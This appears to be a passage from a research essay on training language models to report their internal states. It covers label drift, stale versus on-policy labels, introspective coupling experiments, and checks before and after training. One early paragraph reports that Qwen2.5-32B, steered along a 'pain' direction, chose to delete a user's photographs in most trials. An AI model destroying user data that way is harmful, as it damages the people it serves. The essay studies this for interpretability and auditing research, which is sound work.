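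The name of the state is also uncertain. When Ferrara steered Llama with the pain direction and asked it to complete sentences ending in "I feel:", it mostly produced words about guilt, shame and worthlessness. No completion under any direction contained a word for physical pain. The untrained models may have failed to report "pain" partly because it is the wrong word, but that wouldn't explain why they so often reported that nothing had changed.

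The pain direction still changes what the model does, although the model's reports don't reveal the state and "pain" may not be the right name for it. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete the photographs in 80 per cent of trials under the pain direction, in 29 per cent under sadness and never in the sham runs.

To check whether an adapter works on natural states, an experimenter could give it ordinary texts that produce high or low readings along the direction with no vector added. But those readings come from the text, so the adapter may again be able to infer the answer from the words. Rounding errors avoid this problem because they naturally change the internal state without changing the words, but the changes may be too small to report. A practical compromise is to train on injected states with fixed text, then test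 on natural states and compare the model's reports with those of an outsider who reads the same text.

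## When training changes the state that the label describes

A self-report can be right because the model copied its output or guessed from the text. It can also become right because training moved the internal state towards something easier to report. In Ferrara's adapter training, the correct answer was the vector he had added, so changing the weights could not change the label. Most self-report training takes its labels from the network being trained, so training can change them.

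### How a step on the report moves the state

Suppose a probe with direction w reads the score $s = w \cdot h_{17}$ at the token "is", and the label depends on whether s is positive. The trainer treats the label as a fixed value, so no gradient passes through it. But the model runs both the sentence and the question through layers 1 to 17 before it answers, so the gradient of the report's loss L still reaches the weights θ that produce $h_{17}$. A training step of size η changes the score by about

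$$\Delta s \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta s \cdot \nabla_\theta L$$

The score stays the same only if the two gradients are orthogonal, and there is no reason to expect that in a network with shared weights.

No gradient passes through the label, so the optimiser never calculates how changing the label would lower the loss. The state can still drift towards a form that is easier to report, because wrong reports produce larger gradients than correct ones and so keep changing the shared weights. Training is therefore more likely to settle on weights that make the state easy to report, either because the model has learned to read the state or because the state has become simpler.

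In an extreme case, training might make a router that had used eight experts equally often choose expert 12 for every token. The model could then score 100 per cent by always answering "12", and every label would be true. A penalty for changing the model's output would probably prevent this, since the model needs its other experts. But it might not stop the router from relying more on the current token and less on the context, which would also make the expert easier to report.

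Premakumar and colleagues (2024) found a precedent in smaller networks. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, they trained image and text classifiers to predict their own internal states as a side task. The networks became simpler by two measures, a narrower spread of weights and a lower real log canonical threshold, an estimate of effective complexity. The effect grew as the side task counted for more in training. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes that a network learning to predict itself also learns to simplify itself, because simpler states are easier to predict.

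### Stale labels and on-policy labels

A trainer could avoid rewarding such drift by computing every label once, from the original weights. But as the weights change, some of these labels go stale: they describe a state the model no longer has. Geiping argues that a model can learn a stale label only from cues in the context, because the state it describes doesn't occur in the current pass. He therefore uses on-policy labels, which he computes from the current weights. These are always true of the model in training, but they don't prevent the state from drifting.

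The argument about stale labels is too strong as it stands, because an old label usually still has something to do with the current state. Suppose a share d of the labels has changed since the start of training. A model that reads its current state perfectly still matches about 1 − d of the old labels, while a reporter that uses only the text matches some share T. Reading the state remains the better strategy as long as

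$$d < 1 - T$$

Geiping's lookup table answered 19.0 per cent of basic routing questions and 76.5 per cent of lens-probability questions correctly. A model that read its state perfectly would match the training labels more often than the table until about 81 per cent of the routing labels were out of date, but only until about 24 per cent of the lens labels were. The real margins are smaller, because a model reads its state imperfectly and can use more of the text than the table does. Stale labels therefore do the most harm where the text already predicts the label well.

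### Label change in Geiping's models

Geiping compared the labels before and after training and found that they changed considerably for most kinds of question. The penalty that keeps his models close to their original behaviour doesn't prevent this, because many internal states can produce nearly the same output.

On items whose label had changed, the trained models mostly gave the current label instead of the original one. This rules out that they had simply memorised how the original network behaved, but not that they were guessing from the text. The training supplied current labels at every step, so a model using a rule such as "this token usually goes to expert 12" would also have updated that rule as the labels changed.

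Geiping calls the drift "expressly a goal" because he hypothesizes that internal decisions a model can put into words may also become more reliable. His results give this little support so far, since linear probes read the hidden states about as accurately after training as before.

Whether the drift matters depends on what the reports are for. A developer who wants a model that can describe itself may welcome a state that is easier to describe, as long as the state still serves the same function. An auditor who wants to know whether the original model had a hidden objective cannot rely on these reports alone, because they describe the model after training changed it.

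### Explanations that followed the model's behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested what happens when the labels stay fixed and the model moves. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its response would change if they removed a cue from the prompt. Every label came from the original model's behaviour, and a penalty kept the trained model's behaviour close to the original's. There were three tasks:

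- In multiple-choice questions, the cue was a hint such as "Hint: A".
- In moral judgements of Reddit posts, it was a system prompt that framed the story.
- In requests that the model might refuse, it was a description of the user, such as a sex-education teacher.

The model's behaviour drifted despite the penalty, so on some test items the correct explanation differed between the original and current models. On those items, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour rather than the original model's 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for Reddit posts and 63 per cent for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, the model explained the original model's behaviour better than its own. Its answers on the hint task matched the original model's about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent with the penalty.

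These results are better evidence than Geiping's that reports can track a model's behaviour as it changes, because the new behaviour never appeared in the labels. But the new behaviour might have been easier to explain, so Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the first model's new behaviour and explanations. The copy explained that behaviour correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, as often as the first model explained the original model's behaviour. The new behaviour was therefore no easier to explain in general, yet the first model explained it correctly 88 per cent of the time.

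That check doesn't show whether the behaviour had moved towards this particular model's explanations. Another experiment suggests that such a shift probably doesn't account for all of the accuracy. Guo and colleagues added multiple-choice questions about invented science to the training data, with answers but no explanations. The model then explained its behaviour on these questions with 90.5 per cent accuracy, and on new nonsense questions with 79.8 per cent. A model without the nonsense training explained the same behaviour only at chance. The added data had changed the model's behaviour, and its explanations then changed to match.

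### How far the labels can be wrong

Guo and colleagues think that coupling depends on how closely the labels match the model's current behaviour during training. In one test, they recomputed the labels at every step and corrupted a fixed share of them. With at least 70 per cent of the labels correct, the trained model explained itself better than it explained the original model. At 60 per cent or below, its explanations of both collapsed.

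The 70 per cent threshold doesn't hold in general. The test used five times the usual learning rate, because the wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate. In another experiment, the labels came from Llama-3.1-8B and agreed with Qwen's on only 53 per cent of examples. Qwen still explained its own behaviour better than Llama's, though its accuracy on itself fell from 88 to 69 per cent.

Two other results don't fit the hypothesis either. Higher learning rates moved the model further from its original behaviour, which should have weakened the coupling, but the advantage for its own behaviour grew. When Guo and colleagues trained small adapters instead of the whole network, the smaller ones showed no advantage, even though their behaviour also drifted. The conference abstract says that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar enough to current behaviour. The full paper reports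 these exceptions and says, more cautiously, that several factors may be involved.

### Does this contradict the argument about stale labels?

Models trained on fixed labels learned something that followed their current behaviour, even on items where the labels were out of date. This contradicts the strong version of the claim, in which a model can learn out-of-date labels only from context cues.

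These experiments provide much less evidence about labels for internal states, because their targets were behaviours. A model can explain its behaviour by working out what it would answer and reporting that. It does this with its current weights, so the explanation tends to describe the current model even if the training labels came from an older one. Guo and colleagues copied activations between prompts and found some evidence that models reuse the computation behind their answers when explaining them. In the coupled model, copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the untrained one.

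The model can't answer a question about layer 17 by repeating its output. It never has to name its top-scoring expert to answer a user, so it has no existing route from that state to a word that the report could reuse. Training has to build one, and labels that no longer match the state would make this harder. The penalty also helps less, because it keeps the model's behaviour, but not its internal states, close to the old labels. One could test this directly by training one copy of Geiping's model on stored labels and another on current ones, then comparing how well each reports its own routing.

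### When the question changes the state

Asking a model about a state can also change that state, even without training. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used the same four kinds of probe and rating as in their earlier work on mood, but read the probes both before the question and at the token where the model begins its answer.

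The question about feelings moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the reading at the same position after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far, so the mention of feelings did not cause the shift. The ratings were also more closely related to the reading after the question than to the reading before it. Among the models and states with a clear positive relationship, the earlier reading explained 2.0 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and the later one explained 13.6 per cent.

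The later figure may be partly circular because, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge, a probe at that token might detect the rating the model is about to give. A trainer who took labels from that token could then be grading the report against a state that already encodes it.

The question leaves the earlier state intact because tokens in these models attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so a later question can't change the vectors at earlier positions. The model could still use those vectors, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it does. Geiping's questions avoid the displacement because they quote a token from an earlier turn, whose activations were computed before the question. A question about how the model feels "right now" doesn't specify which state, so the trainer should at least take the label from before the question.

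### Checks before and after training

To measure how much training changes the labels, the experimenter needs a frozen copy of the original model. Running the same test texts through both versions gives each text an old label and a new one. Comparing the old and new distributions shows whether the labels have collapsed onto a few values. But the distributions can stay the same while many individual labels change, so the experimenter should also count the texts whose labels changed.

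The next step is to score the trained model's reports against both sets of labels. If C is the share of items whose label changed, and $a_{\text{new}}$ and $a_{\text{old}}$ are the shares of those items on which the report matches the new and old labels, the two overall accuracies differ by

$$A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}} = C\,(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose 5 per cent of the labels changed, and on those items the report matches the new label 80 per cent of the time and the old one 10 per cent. The overall score against the new labels is then only 3.5 percentage points higher than the score against the old ones, so the changed items need to be scored separately.

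A good score on the new labels doesn't show that they are as hard to guess as the old ones. The experimenter should recompute the lookup table and the other simple baselines from the trained model's labels. Geiping lists one lookup score per question type beside the results of several training runs, although each run changed the weights differently. A lookup table built for each run would show whether its router had come to depend more on the current token. Training a fresh copy on the new labels, as Guo and colleagues did, tests for subtler kinds of simplification.

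Probe labels need a further check because a probe fitted to the original network may mislabel the trained network's states. If training rotates the direction that represents a positive review, the old probe's label can change even though the network still represents the review as positive. The experimenter can refit the probe on the trained model's activations, using the same human ratings, and compare the two probes on new texts. If their labels differ, the apparent drift may be a measurement error. Router labels require no refitting because the label is the router's own choice.

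Researchers can also prevent the drift by keeping the model under study fixed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues trained only a separate explainer, which began as a copy of that model. The labels then never become outdated, but the researchers concede that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because the explainer changes while the model it explains doesn't.

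A trainer who wants the model to report on itself could instead freeze layers 1 to 17 and train only the layers above. The state after layer 17 would then be the same as before for any given text, so a change in that state could not explain a better report. However, the model may not learn to report as well this way. In the experiments on Qwen3-14B's preferences, the reports improved most when the researchers trained only the early layers, the ones this method would freeze. An adapter that stays off until the first token of the question would avoid that conflict. It could change every layer while the model processes the question, but the original weights would still produce all the activations for the passage the question is about.
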